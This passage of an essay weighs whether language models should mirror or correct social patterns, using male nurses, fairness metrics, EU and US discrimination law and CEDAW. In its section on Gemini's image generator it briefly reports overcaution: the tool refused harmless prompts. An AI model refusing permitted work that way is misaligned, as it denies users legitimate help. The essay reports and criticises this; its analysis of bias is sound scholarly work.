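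However, proportional output also repeats harmful views most often when they are popular, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest restricting a model to reasonable answers and matching the population's distribution among those. Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and in practice it will often be the developer, even though this argument for mirroring rests on distrust of the developer's judgement. A developer who mirrors the population out of humility can make fewer decisions about norms, but still has to make some of the hardest ones.

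### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers need a model to answer as people do, even when the researchers dislike the answers. In silicon sampling, a researcher writes a set of personas (for example, a 54-year-old woman with a college degree who votes Republican), asks a model to answer a survey question as each one, and tallies the replies as if real people had given them. This costs far less than a survey, and researchers have used it to test questionnaires and to simulate how opinions spread. A health ministry could use simulated parents to test a campaign to recruit male nurses before paying for advertisements.

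A corrected model would spoil that test. If it has learned never to express the view that nursing is women's work, the simulated parents will all approve of the campaign and the ministry will learn nothing about the real ones. For this test, the simulated parents should express unpleasant views as often as real parents do. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes models' tendency to give socially approved answers where representative ones are wanted, and tries to reduce it by changing the prompts.

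The need is real, but meeting it may not require a model that mirrors people by default. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas for each question. The combined answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, meaning that nearly half of the probability would have to move to match them. When the researchers instead asked the model, without personas, to estimate how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22. A ministry that only wants to know what share of parents would object could ask for an estimate, and how the model itself answers the question would not matter much.

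Researchers could use a specialised model for studies that need separate simulated people, such as those examining how people influence one another. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* warns that even this use can flatten groups or turn them into caricatures, and so reinforce stereotypes when synthetic people replace real ones.

The case for building models that can mirror a population on request is stronger than the case for making every public chatbot do so unprompted.

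### "What you see is what you get"

Much of the case for mirroring rests on an assumption about what observed figures measure. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) states this assumption formally for algorithms that make decisions about people, using college admissions as an example. The construct space contains the traits a college would like to judge but nobody can measure directly, such as potential or grit. The observed space contains what the college can record, such as grades and test scores, and the decision space contains the outcomes.

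"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the construct space (people's true traits) and the observed space (their recorded traits) are essentially the same. More exactly, the distance between any two people may differ between the two spaces by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01. With that limit, if two applicants differ by 0.30 in true potential, their records must differ by 0.29 to 0.31. Lenders make the same kind of assumption when they treat loan default as a stand-in for creditworthiness, an example from *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

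If the assumption holds, a college that treats similar records similarly will also treat similar applicants similarly, which isn't guaranteed otherwise. Friedler and colleagues contrast this assumption with another, that "we're all equal", meaning that groups hardly differ in the underlying traits. Under that assumption, a gap between groups' records comes from biased measurement or unequal circumstances. They cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, function differently for African American test-takers. Nobody can check either assumption directly, because nobody can observe the underlying traits, but a college can adopt one as a policy without believing it.

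Their framework concerns decisions about real people, but it is also useful for the nurse example. If the model's task is to report who works as a nurse, it can use the employment figure without further assumptions. Someone who takes 12.7% as the share of men among people suited to nursing, or among people who would like to do it, assumes that what you see is what you get. In particular, they assume that careers advice and the fear of ridicule have not kept willing men away.

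A defender of mirroring can point out that the case for an even split often assumes men and women would choose nursing equally if nothing steered them. Neither this assumption nor the defender's own can be tested. The defender's may look safer because it is tied to recorded behaviour, though theorists of preference dispute how much deference such behaviour deserves. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an even split is natural. It does not answer someone who wants an even split because of its effect on readers, since that person need not believe anything about men's hidden preferences.

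### Sampling in proportion

Park disputes the assumption, which he finds common among critics, that a language model must be free of all bias. He argues that if the training text represents the population well enough, the model's probabilities are sound, and stereotyping comes from the decoder, the part of the system that turns probabilities into words. A decoder that always picks the most likely word shows a large majority as if it were everyone. If it instead picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, Park argues, stereotyping or underrepresentation "might not occur". That would make much of the dispute unnecessary, though Park thinks outdated training data does call for active debiasing.

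The argument for mirroring works arithmetically for nurses. If a model samples a nurse's sex in proportion to the workforce instead of always choosing the likeliest sex, the distance between its output and the workforce falls from 0.127 to roughly zero, and nobody has to choose an ideal distribution.

Actual stories are different. Rios-Sialer sampled 200 of the love stories from Claude 3.5 Haiku with no opening words and at a temperature of 1, the setting at which a model samples in proportion to its probabilities. The judges' average score was 1.7% for a male nurse and 72.6% for a female one; in the remainder, the nurse's sex was presumably unclear. Even excluding those unclear cases, only about 2 nurses in 100 were men. The nurse was almost always called Sarah. This sample came from one small model and one prompt, and a love story may include clichés that a story about a night shift would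 not. Still, *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* found something similar in 2024 in four other models, which used "she" for the nurse in 98% to 100% of stories.

 That study requested 500 nurse stories from each model.

Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, and sampling in proportion to them reproduces the change, so the decoder is not to blame. Jang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task unrelated to gender. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then ran the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. They calculated that recovering a 70/30 split in the most lopsided cases would take a temperature near 17, but the service allows a maximum of 2. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, the average distance from the requested distributions rose at each stage of post-training,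 from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end.

Park's argument therefore applies best to base models, which few members of the public use. Even for base models, it holds only if the training text represents the workforce, but OLMo's training text mentions men and women in proportions that differ from their shares of jobs.

Sampling also doesn't change the content of the stories. When Rios-Sialer supplied the opening "the nurse and his partner", the score for same-sex couples was 19.9%, compared with 0.7% for "the nurse and her partner". There is nothing wrong with a story about a gay nurse, but the model associates male nurses with same-sex couples and doesn't do the same for female nurses. A batch with exactly 13 men could still show that association in full.

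Developers could instead train a model to match a distribution. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards varied answers, weighted so that the ideal result matches the raters' split. If raters prefer the male nurse 60 times in 100, the model would then produce 60 men in 100 instead of 89, which reflects the raters' preferences accurately but the workforce poorly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains on survey data about people's values instead, and notes that few earlier papers had tried to align a model's output distribution. For a single trait such as a nurse's sex, a developer could have an ordinary program draw a random number and pass the result to the model. All of these methods require somebody to supply the target, so proportional sampling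 is a deliberate policy like any other.

### Which nurses, and in which year?

Supplying the target means choosing a population and a date. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, in 2011 men were 9.6% of registered nurses, more than three times their share in 1970, and 41% of nurse anaesthetists. USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?* reports that women were 90.5% of nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, in 2025, which leaves 9.5% for men. If a character in a story is described only as "a nurse", any of these figures could be the target.

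Defenders of mirroring can reply that context often determines which reference group to use. A story set in an operating theatre in 2011 has a natural reference group, and a developer can publish the default used for stories that give no setting. Plausible American and British figures for the share of registered nurses who are men in recent years run from about 10% to 13%, so they differ from each other far less than they differ from 50%. People who favour correcting must also choose a target, and they can't take it from census data.

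This reply is convincing for occupations but much less so for opinions. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general model such as ChatGPT, and note that for many open-ended questions, nobody has recorded how often people give each answer. The year also matters. *ChronoCulture* tests models against survey answers from different periods, using some prompts that name a year and some that don't. If a question about working mothers doesn't specify a date or country, the model has no obvious population to match, and matching its users, people in its developer's country or all of humanity would produce different answers.

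### Averages and individuals

Defenders of mirroring can agree that a group average provides little information about any one person. Mirroring means matching the population's mix across many outputs. Some nurses are men, so a model that treats every individual as typical, and makes every nurse a woman, does not match that mix. When a prompt contains facts about a particular person, the model should use them.

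The reply is sound, but guessing in proportion can make a model less accurate. If a model must guess the sex of real nurses and knows nothing else about them, it is right 87.3% of the time when it always guesses "woman". When it guesses in proportion, it is right only 77.8% of the time (0.873² + 0.127²), because most of the nurses it labels "man" are women. Proportional sampling suits invented characters, where there is no fact to get wrong. For a real person, as when a translation needs a pronoun, it produces more errors than always guessing the stereotype, and it is better to ask or to leave the sex open.

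Simulated groups can also lose their variety. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) raises a concern about flattened identities that applies to any model answering "as a woman" or "as a nurse", because a model given a persona with only a few traits tends to give the typical answer for people with those traits.

### A mirror that lags behind

Training data comes from the past, so a mirroring model may depict society as it used to be. A model built on figures from 1970 would make 3 in 100 nurses in its stories male, so nursing would look less open to a boy reading them today than it really is. Defenders of mirroring answer that this is a reason to update the data. Park concedes the same point by making an exception for outdated data.

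Using out-of-date figures would cause a small error for nurses. The male share of nurses rose by about 0.17 percentage points a year between 1970 and 2011, so figures ten years out of date would be wrong by about two nurses in 100. Attitudes can change faster than workforces, and the lag is harder to measure for a model that mirrors text because a collection of books and web pages has no single date.

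Updating a model to match new statistics works well if the model doesn't influence people's choices. If stories about nurses affect who applies to nursing school, new labour statistics partly reflect earlier stories, and a model that copies those statistics helps keep them the same. Defenders of mirroring would then have to argue that the influence is slight, or that developers have no right to use it.

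## The case for correcting existing patterns

Supporters of correction argue that existing patterns are not neutral. If unfair treatment helped produce a pattern, a model that copies it passes the unfairness on. In 1979 Joe Hogan, a working nurse in Mississippi, applied for a nursing degree at the state's university for women, which rejected him because he was a man. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that excluding men helped perpetuate the view of nursing as a job only for women. Rules like this one helped produce the gender gap in today's nursing workforce, although nobody knows how much of the gap they explain.

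Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make the same claim about automated decisions in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They argue that copying past decisions is neutral only for someone satisfied with how people made them. Their main example is the algorithm that awarded school grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting the A-level exams that decide university places. The algorithm worked in the sense that it reproduced past results. But because it fitted each school's grades to those results, earlier students' performance capped the marks of an outstanding student at a weak school. Poorer students and those from ethnic minorities lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead, which helped the students affected but did not address why their schools had lagged.

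Even if keeping a pattern is always a choice, showing that the choice is a bad one requires evidence about that pattern. For employment, Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which science faculty assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager's job. They judged the applicant less competent, and offered a lower salary, when the name was female. Wachter and colleagues also concede that a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality has no reason to object when a model preserves it.

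### Metrics that preserve bias

Engineers check automated decisions with fairness metrics, which are formulas for comparing how a system treats different groups. Many metrics use labels, the recorded answers for past cases, such as whether an assessor judged an applicant to be qualified. Wachter and colleagues call a metric "bias preserving" if a system that reproduces the labels perfectly always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. A system that perfectly copies the judgements of prejudiced assessors therefore passes any bias preserving metric.

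They applied this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review of the field and classified 13 as bias preserving, 11 of them without conditions. The other two, which forbid the direct use of a trait such as sex, qualify only if a system can predict the labels perfectly without using that trait. The count covers metrics that researchers had proposed by 2018 and doesn't measure how often companies use each one.

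Equalised odds is one of the bias-preserving metrics. Write Y for the label (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified) and Ŷ for the system's decision (1 for selected, 0 for rejected). A system satisfies equalised odds if, for both values of y,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, woman)

Men and women whom the assessors judged qualified must have the same chance of selection, and so must men and women whom the assessors judged unqualified. A system that copies the assessors' labels always meets this requirement, however unfair the labels are, because it selects everyone judged qualified and nobody judged unqualified, regardless of sex.

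Demographic parity, a bias-transforming metric, leaves the labels out:

P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

A system that copies the labels satisfies this only if the assessors happened to approve the same share of men and women.

### A hiring example

Suppose a hospital has 100 management posts to fill, and 100 men and 100 women apply. It trains a system on past assessments, which were biased against women, and by that standard 60 of the men and 40 of the women are labelled qualified. The table compares a system that copies the labels, and so meets equalised odds, with one that selects equal numbers of men and women, and so meets demographic parity. The second system follows the labels as far as an even split allows.

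| | Copying the labels | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 | 50 |
| Women selected | 40 | 50 |
| Men labelled qualified but rejected | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |
| Women labelled qualified but rejected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Men labelled unqualified but selected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Women labelled unqualified but selected | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |

Measured against the labels, the even split makes 20 mistakes, all favouring women, and copying makes none. A hospital that checked only equalised odds would keep the copying system.

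No useful system can meet both metrics here. The gap between the two selection rates equals the gap between the labelled rates (0.6 − 0.4) multiplied by the difference in the chance of selection between people labelled qualified and people labelled unqualified. To close the gap, the system would have to give both the same chance, which means ignoring qualifications. The hospital has to choose between the metrics, and the choice depends on how much it trusts the labels.

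Suppose the hospital could discover that 50 men and 50 women are actually qualified, and that the assessors had passed ten unqualified men and failed ten qualified women. A system that copies the assessors' labels would hire all 50 qualified men, ten unqualified men and only 40 of the 50 qualified women. Measured against the applicants' actual qualifications, the system fails equalised odds, but in practice the hospital can't detect this because it only has the labels.

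An even split would correct all 20 of the assessors' mistakes only if the hospital dropped exactly the ten overrated men and added exactly the ten underrated women, and it doesn't know which applicants those are. If it drops ten of the 60 men at random, about eight of them will be qualified, and if it adds ten of the 60 rejected women at random, about eight will be unqualified. About 83% of qualified men and the same share of qualified women would then get a post, but about 17 of the new managers would be unqualified, compared with ten under the copying system. Reassessing the applicants, perhaps with their names removed, would work better than adjusting the totals.

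The labels might also be accurate. If fewer women are ready for the job because the hospital gave them less training, the even split gives posts to ten women who will struggle. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues argue that a bank that blindly enforces demographic parity may lend to people whom past unfairness left too poor to repay, and bankrupt some of them.

Conditional demographic parity, another of Wachter and colleagues' bias-transforming metrics, compares men and women who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. The result depends heavily on what the employer chooses. A hospital that compared only applicants with ten years of unbroken service could report equal treatment while excluding most mothers. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people wherever the law aims at substantive equality. The main advantage, in their view, is that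 someone has to state openly which disparities are acceptable.

Their test also applies, by analogy, to the distance measures used in the case for mirroring. A model that copies the workforce perfectly is at distance zero from it, however the workforce came about, so a developer who adopts that measure has already accepted the workforce as the standard. A story, though, has no qualified applicant for the model to wrongly reject, so for fiction the classification can expose this assumption but can't supply another target.

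### Where the law already disfavours copying

Employers in the European Union can't always defend a pattern on the grounds that they only continued it. Under EU law, an apparently neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage counts as illegal indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries. The rule is the same for everyone, but it can carry an existing pay gap into the next job.

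Wachter and colleagues extend this reasoning to fairness metrics. They argue that if an employer in a field with a history of unjustified inequality uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions, a rejected applicant has much of the evidence she needs to start a case. The employer must then justify the practice, which will be hard if a bias-transforming metric would have served the same aim with less disadvantage to women.

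The argument is strong when the system's own results show a gap. The hospital's system, for example, selected 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The argument is weaker when the only evidence is that the field has been unfair in the past, because a court may still want to know what this employer's system does. The law also sets no fixed threshold. Weerts and colleagues warn practitioners that if they ask what metric value would make a system lawful, the answer is usually "it depends".

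These rules protect people who apply for jobs or buy services, but they do little about the content of stories. Weerts and colleagues note that the EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services makes exceptions for the media, advertising and education. A legal case for correcting the nurse stories needs a duty that covers stereotypes themselves, such as the one in CEDAW.

### From the treaty to the model

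An argument from CEDAW to the behaviour of AI models needs three premises:

1. States must take appropriate measures to modify patterns of conduct based on stereotyped roles.
2. What models write helps to form those patterns.
3. States must regulate private actors whose products have this effect.

If all three are true, states must regulate how models portray women and men.

The first premise is close to the text of Article 5(a), so a state party can dispute it only through a reservation or a narrow reading of "appropriate".

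The second is a claim about cause and effect, which a treaty cannot establish. In its March draft of General Recommendation 41, the CEDAW Committee named digital and social media, advertising and entertainment among the influences that "shape, reiterate, and reinforce norms". The Committee didn't cite evidence for this, and a model's effect on its readers might be smaller or larger than that of a television series. The argument also requires the effect to be large enough for regulation to make a difference, since it would be hard to call a measure appropriate if it changed nothing.

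Lawyers usually support the third premise by dividing a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. According to the International Commission of Jurists, the duty to protect requires states to exercise due diligence in preventing and responding to discrimination by private actors. This duty covers a hospital that rejects male nurses, but it doesn't obviously cover a company whose model writes a story about female nurses, because writing such a story doesn't discriminate against anyone.

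For that company, the premise has to rest on Article 5 itself. The article refers to the conduct "of men and women", most of which is private, so a duty that applied only to officials would achieve very little. The Committee took the broader view in its draft. That interpretation is reasonable, but a government could accept it and still prefer to work through schools and public campaigns.

### Three possible conclusions

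Even if we grant all the premises, "states must regulate how models portray women and men" could mean three different things. Governments might have to ensure that models do not amplify stereotypes, do not stereotype by default, or actively challenge stereotypes.

Under a ban on amplification, a model's output could not be more stereotyped than the population it is compared with. For US nurses, a model that makes the nurse a man in about 13 of 100 stories would pass, and one that never does would fail. In a 2024 study, four models called the nurse "she" in at least 98% of stories, a result that the ban would prohibit. The premises support such a ban well, because a state that has promised to weaken a pattern can hardly ignore a widely used product that strengthens it. A regulator would need only a reference population, not a theory of the ideal society, and people who favour mirroring also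 want to avoid amplification.

A rule against stereotyping by default would go further. When the user hasn't specified the nurse's sex, the model could not choose it based on the occupation. It could leave the sex out or give each character an even chance of being a man. Whether a batch of 100 nurses with 13 men would comply is arguable, because it includes men but the occupation still determines each character's chance of being one.

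The premises support this rule in education, where Article 10(c) already covers textbooks. If a ministry revises its reading books and then gives pupils a story generator that makes every nurse a woman, it undoes some of its own work. Outside schools, a state may adopt the rule but is not clearly required to. A stricter reader could reply that Article 5 requires "all" appropriate measures, which surely include an inexpensive and effective default, but that reader would need to show that the default is effective.

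A model with a duty to challenge stereotypes might make more than half the nurses in its stories men, focus a story on their struggle for acceptance, or remind the user that men can be nurses too. The premises don't support a general duty of this kind. A state's duty to challenge stereotypes doesn't extend to every private product, just as its duty to teach children to read doesn't oblige newspapers to give reading lessons.

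The CEDAW Committee seems to have recognised this distinction in its draft. It described the media as having "the potential" to challenge stereotypes and encouraged states to form alliances with them, but it addressed its request for apps and platforms that do so to governments. A ministry could fairly build its own careers chatbot to encourage boys to consider nursing, preferably with a notice telling users so. The duty may also grow. Ortego regards the adopted General Recommendation as a foundation for developing states' obligations further.

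The treaty argument therefore firmly supports a fairly modest correction. Someone who wants every commercial model to actively promote equality needs a moral argument as well. One is that a default of as many male nurses as female ones would barely inconvenience users, since anyone who wants a female nurse can ask for one. A default that follows the workforce, however, gives boys another reason to think nursing isn't for them. This argument also applies in countries that never joined CEDAW, but like the treaty argument, it holds only if stories have some influence on readers.

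### A state's duty is not a developer's

CEDAW binds only states, so a developer can object that the treaty doesn't apply to it. European law doesn't clearly require companies to change society either. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, and Weerts and colleagues explain that the EU's highest court has applied that prohibition directly between private parties. But a company can comply without doing anything to change society. Wachter and colleagues report that several legal scholars infer a limited duty of prevention from the ban on indirect discrimination, but that no clear, general duty of this kind yet exists.

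The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on businesses to avoid infringing people's rights and to address harm in which they are involved. They leave the wider duty to protect and promote rights to states. Under this division, a developer would have good reason not to amplify stereotypes, but if it chose to challenge them, it would need some other justification.

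### When correcting treats individuals differently

Under the even split in the hospital example, ten men lose posts they would have received if the hospital had followed the labels. They could sue, and in much of the world they would have a good case. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law permits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as sex, only under a limited number of exceptions. Indirect discrimination is easier to justify. An employer who adjusts decisions by sex to correct an indirect disadvantage may therefore commit direct discrimination, the more serious wrong.

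The EU's Court of Justice set the limits in a series of cases about public employers. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a post in Bremen's parks department. A local law automatically gave the post to the woman because women held fewer than half the jobs at that level. The Court ruled that EU law did not allow such absolute and unconditional priority.

Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar rule from another German state, but under this one a man could still win if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour. The judges observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of prejudices and stereotypes about women's role in working life, and they accepted this concern as a reason to allow some correction.

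*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule for appointing professors. Universities had to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex even over a better-qualified rival, unless the difference in qualifications was so great that the choice would no longer be objective. The University of Gothenburg appointed a woman ahead of a man whom the selection board had rated more highly, and the Court ruled against the scheme. The Court accepted preference between candidates of equal or nearly equal merit, provided that the employer also considered their individual circumstances.

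The hospital's even split would go further than the Swedish rule, because it would give posts to ten women who are listed as unqualified in the hospital's own records. The hospital could instead reassess everyone, recruit more widely, or use sex to break a near tie after looking at each person. EU legislators have since made a version of the tie-break compulsory for the boards of large listed companies. Those companies had until 30 June 2026 to fill at least 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all board seats with members of the under-represented sex.

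CEDAW is more permissive than this case law. Under Article 4(1), temporary special measures to speed up equality do not count as discrimination. In its March draft, the CEDAW Committee recommended quotas for fields that stereotypes have closed to women. An EU government that follows this recommendation has to find a form of quota the Court of Justice will accept.

American law restricts employers more. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a California county to promote a woman to road dispatcher over a man who had scored two points higher in an interview. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and sex was only one factor in the decision. But in 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of sex or race. A hospital that set a lower threshold for women in its software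 would risk breaking that rule.

The Court has since made it easier to challenge corrections. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because too few minority candidates had done well. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. Its 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions did not concern employment, but it made many employers more cautious.

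The Trump administration moved in the same direction. In January 2025 the president revoked the 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules with unequal effects, the nearest American equivalent of indirect discrimination. The ban on such effects in employment is in a statute, which an executive order can't repeal, so rejected applicants can still sue. An American employer that builds an even split into its hiring software in 2026 is taking a considerable legal risk, and it can't count on federal agencies to pursue the bias that the split was meant to correct.

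This objection applies strongly to adjusting decisions about real people by sex, but hardly at all to changing the characters in a story, because no woman loses a job when a model makes a fictional nurse a man. Cases that affect the user are harder. A careers assistant that tries to balance the professions by recommending nursing to men and engineering to women treats its users differently because of their sex, just as one that does the reverse would. An assistant can avoid this by offering everyone the same range of jobs, which also removes the stereotype.

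### Illusions and realities

The American feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon makes a different criticism. In a passage Annika Knauer quotes on Völkerrechtsblog, MacKinnon writes that the anti-stereotyping approach sets itself "more strongly against illusions than realities". It protects people who are punished for not fitting the stereotype of their sex, such as a father who wants parental leave, but does much less for women who fit the stereotype and suffer anyway.

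Knauer illustrates this with the stereotype that women are mothers. Getting rid of it may help a woman whose employer won't promote her because she might have children. But women who do become mothers face dangers that don't depend on a mistaken generalisation. Knauer cites research suggesting that pregnant people are about three times as likely as others to experience physical and sexual violence, most often from a partner.

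The criticism applies to the nurse stories with little change. Most nurses are women and fit the stereotype. Wachter and colleagues cite research finding that jobs associated with women, including nursing, tend to pay less than others with similar requirements. A batch of stories with 50 male nurses would not raise anyone's wages. A regulator could count characters, which is much easier than raising pay, and report steady progress while nothing changes in hospitals.

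Supporters of correcting can answer that false beliefs can affect real conditions. One explanation for low pay in nursing is the belief that caring comes naturally to women and so is hardly a skill. If that explanation is right, weakening the belief might eventually help nurses. This is plausible, but there are many steps between a model's stories and a hospital's pay scale, and each needs evidence.

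In its March draft, the CEDAW Committee described care work as "severely underpaid and undervalued" and asked states for adequate pay, safe conditions and social protection for care workers, as well as measures against stereotypes. MacKinnon's criticism is a reason to insist on both material support and better depictions, and to be suspicious of any government that offers only better depictions, which are cheaper.

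MacKinnon objects that attacking stereotypes changes too little, but this is not a reason to prefer mirroring, because a model that reproduces existing patterns changes even less. If she is right, developers who want to correct these patterns should care less about the sex of fictional nurses and more about answers that directly affect women's circumstances. A nurse may ask a model what salary to request, and if it bases its figure on what women have accepted in the past, she may ask for too little. A pregnant woman may describe her partner's behaviour and ask whether it is normal, and the model should not base its answer on how common such behaviour is.

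## The case for separating description from recommendation

A third position in the debate is that a model should report existing patterns accurately when a user asks how the world is, but should not count those patterns as reasons when a user asks how to treat people. For example, a pregnant woman who asks how common violence like her partner's is, rather than whether it is acceptable, needs the true figure.

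The distinction goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. If most managers are men, it doesn't follow that the next one should be a man. Separating description from recommendation gives supporters of mirroring the accuracy they want and supporters of correcting the fair decisions they want, but it works only if a model can tell whether it is being asked for a description or a recommendation.

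### Gemini's image generator

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a tool for generating images of people. Some users who asked for historical figures received images of Black Vikings, or of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Gizmodo (2024) also reported that the tool appeared to refuse to generate images of white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). By 22 February, Google had paused the feature.

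The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious over time that it refused harmless prompts.

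Raghavan did not describe the tuning, but OpenAI had announced a comparable adjustment to its DALL-E 2 image generator in 2022, which took effect when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. A trigger like that would produce the soldiers, because the prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify ethnicity, even though the date and the army largely determine what the soldier should look like. A request for a dog walker includes no such details. The same instruction can therefore produce reasonable pictures for one prompt and false ones for another, and Google's mistake was to apply it regardless of context.

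Opponents of correction often cite the incident. It is good evidence against altering pictures that viewers will take as a record of the past, but it has little bearing on pictures of dog walkers, for which Raghavan continued to defend showing a range of people.

Text models have made similar mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested casting Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China.

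### Can models report a difference?

The way developers test for bias may have encouraged such answers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 are based on the idea that a fair model treats every group identically. A model that denied all differences between groups could do very well on those 32.

They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test the opposite ability. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of them. One set covers which groups were overrepresented in an occupation in 2020, and another covers when American law lets an employer treat groups differently. A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction has a "difference awareness" of 0.6. If it also singles out a group in 200 of another 1,000 questions where it shouldn't, its "contextual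 awareness" is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

Of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. The researchers then told three of the larger models to avoid bias, using instructions that others had proposed. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was, a text version of Gemini's error. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so a general instruction in either direction doesn't solve the problem.

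### Can models keep the difference out of a judgement?

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, tested both halves of the position using 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy. They asked models objective questions about which sex or race has the highest or lowest figure. They also asked subjective questions about four invented people, such as which of them is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. On the subjective questions, they expect a fair model to choose at random, so that each group comes up equally often.

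They also proved that no model can be both accurate and even-handed in its answers to the same question. With two possible answers and a share *a* of correct responses, evenness can be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Evenness is 1 when a model names men and women equally often and 0 when it always names the same sex. A model that is right 90% of the time can't score above about 0.47 for evenness. Supporters of separation can accept this limit because they want accuracy for one kind of question and evenness for the other, which the limit doesn't prevent.

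The six language models came close to doing so for gender. They answered 84% to 97% of the objective questions about men and women correctly and averaged at least 97 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. They answered only 40% to 55% of the objective questions about race correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Four image generators did little better than chance on the facts about gender.

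The separation weakened when the researchers included the relevant statistic in a subjective question, and the models used a fact about a group to judge individuals. When told which sex had the highest rate of something and asked who was most likely to show it, the models chose a person of that sex 66% to 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

### One scenario, two questions

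A more direct test is to put both questions to a model about the same two people. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, usually a white man, and one from a marginalised group. The descriptive prompt asks which outcome is most likely in the real world. The normative prompt makes the model the decision-maker and asks what the outcome should be.

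Bhargava and colleagues call the ability they are testing normative–descriptive calibration. They measure how often a model treats the candidates equally under each prompt, and subtract:

separation = share equal when deciding − share equal when predicting

In the customer service scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave both customers the same outcome when it was deciding, but predicted the same outcome only 2% of the time, so its separation was 0.98. GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to both prompts every time, so its separation was zero. The table shows the averages across the six domains.

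| Model | Main test | Main test, no order to pick one | Short prompts | Short prompts without "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

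In 255 scenarios, nearly all in hiring and housing, the main test told the deciding model to select one candidate, so the model could treat the candidates equally only by disobeying. Every model's score rose when the researchers removed this instruction. The forced choices were also flawed because the main test always listed the privileged candidate first, and all six models tended to pick whichever candidate came first. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers reversed the candidates' order.

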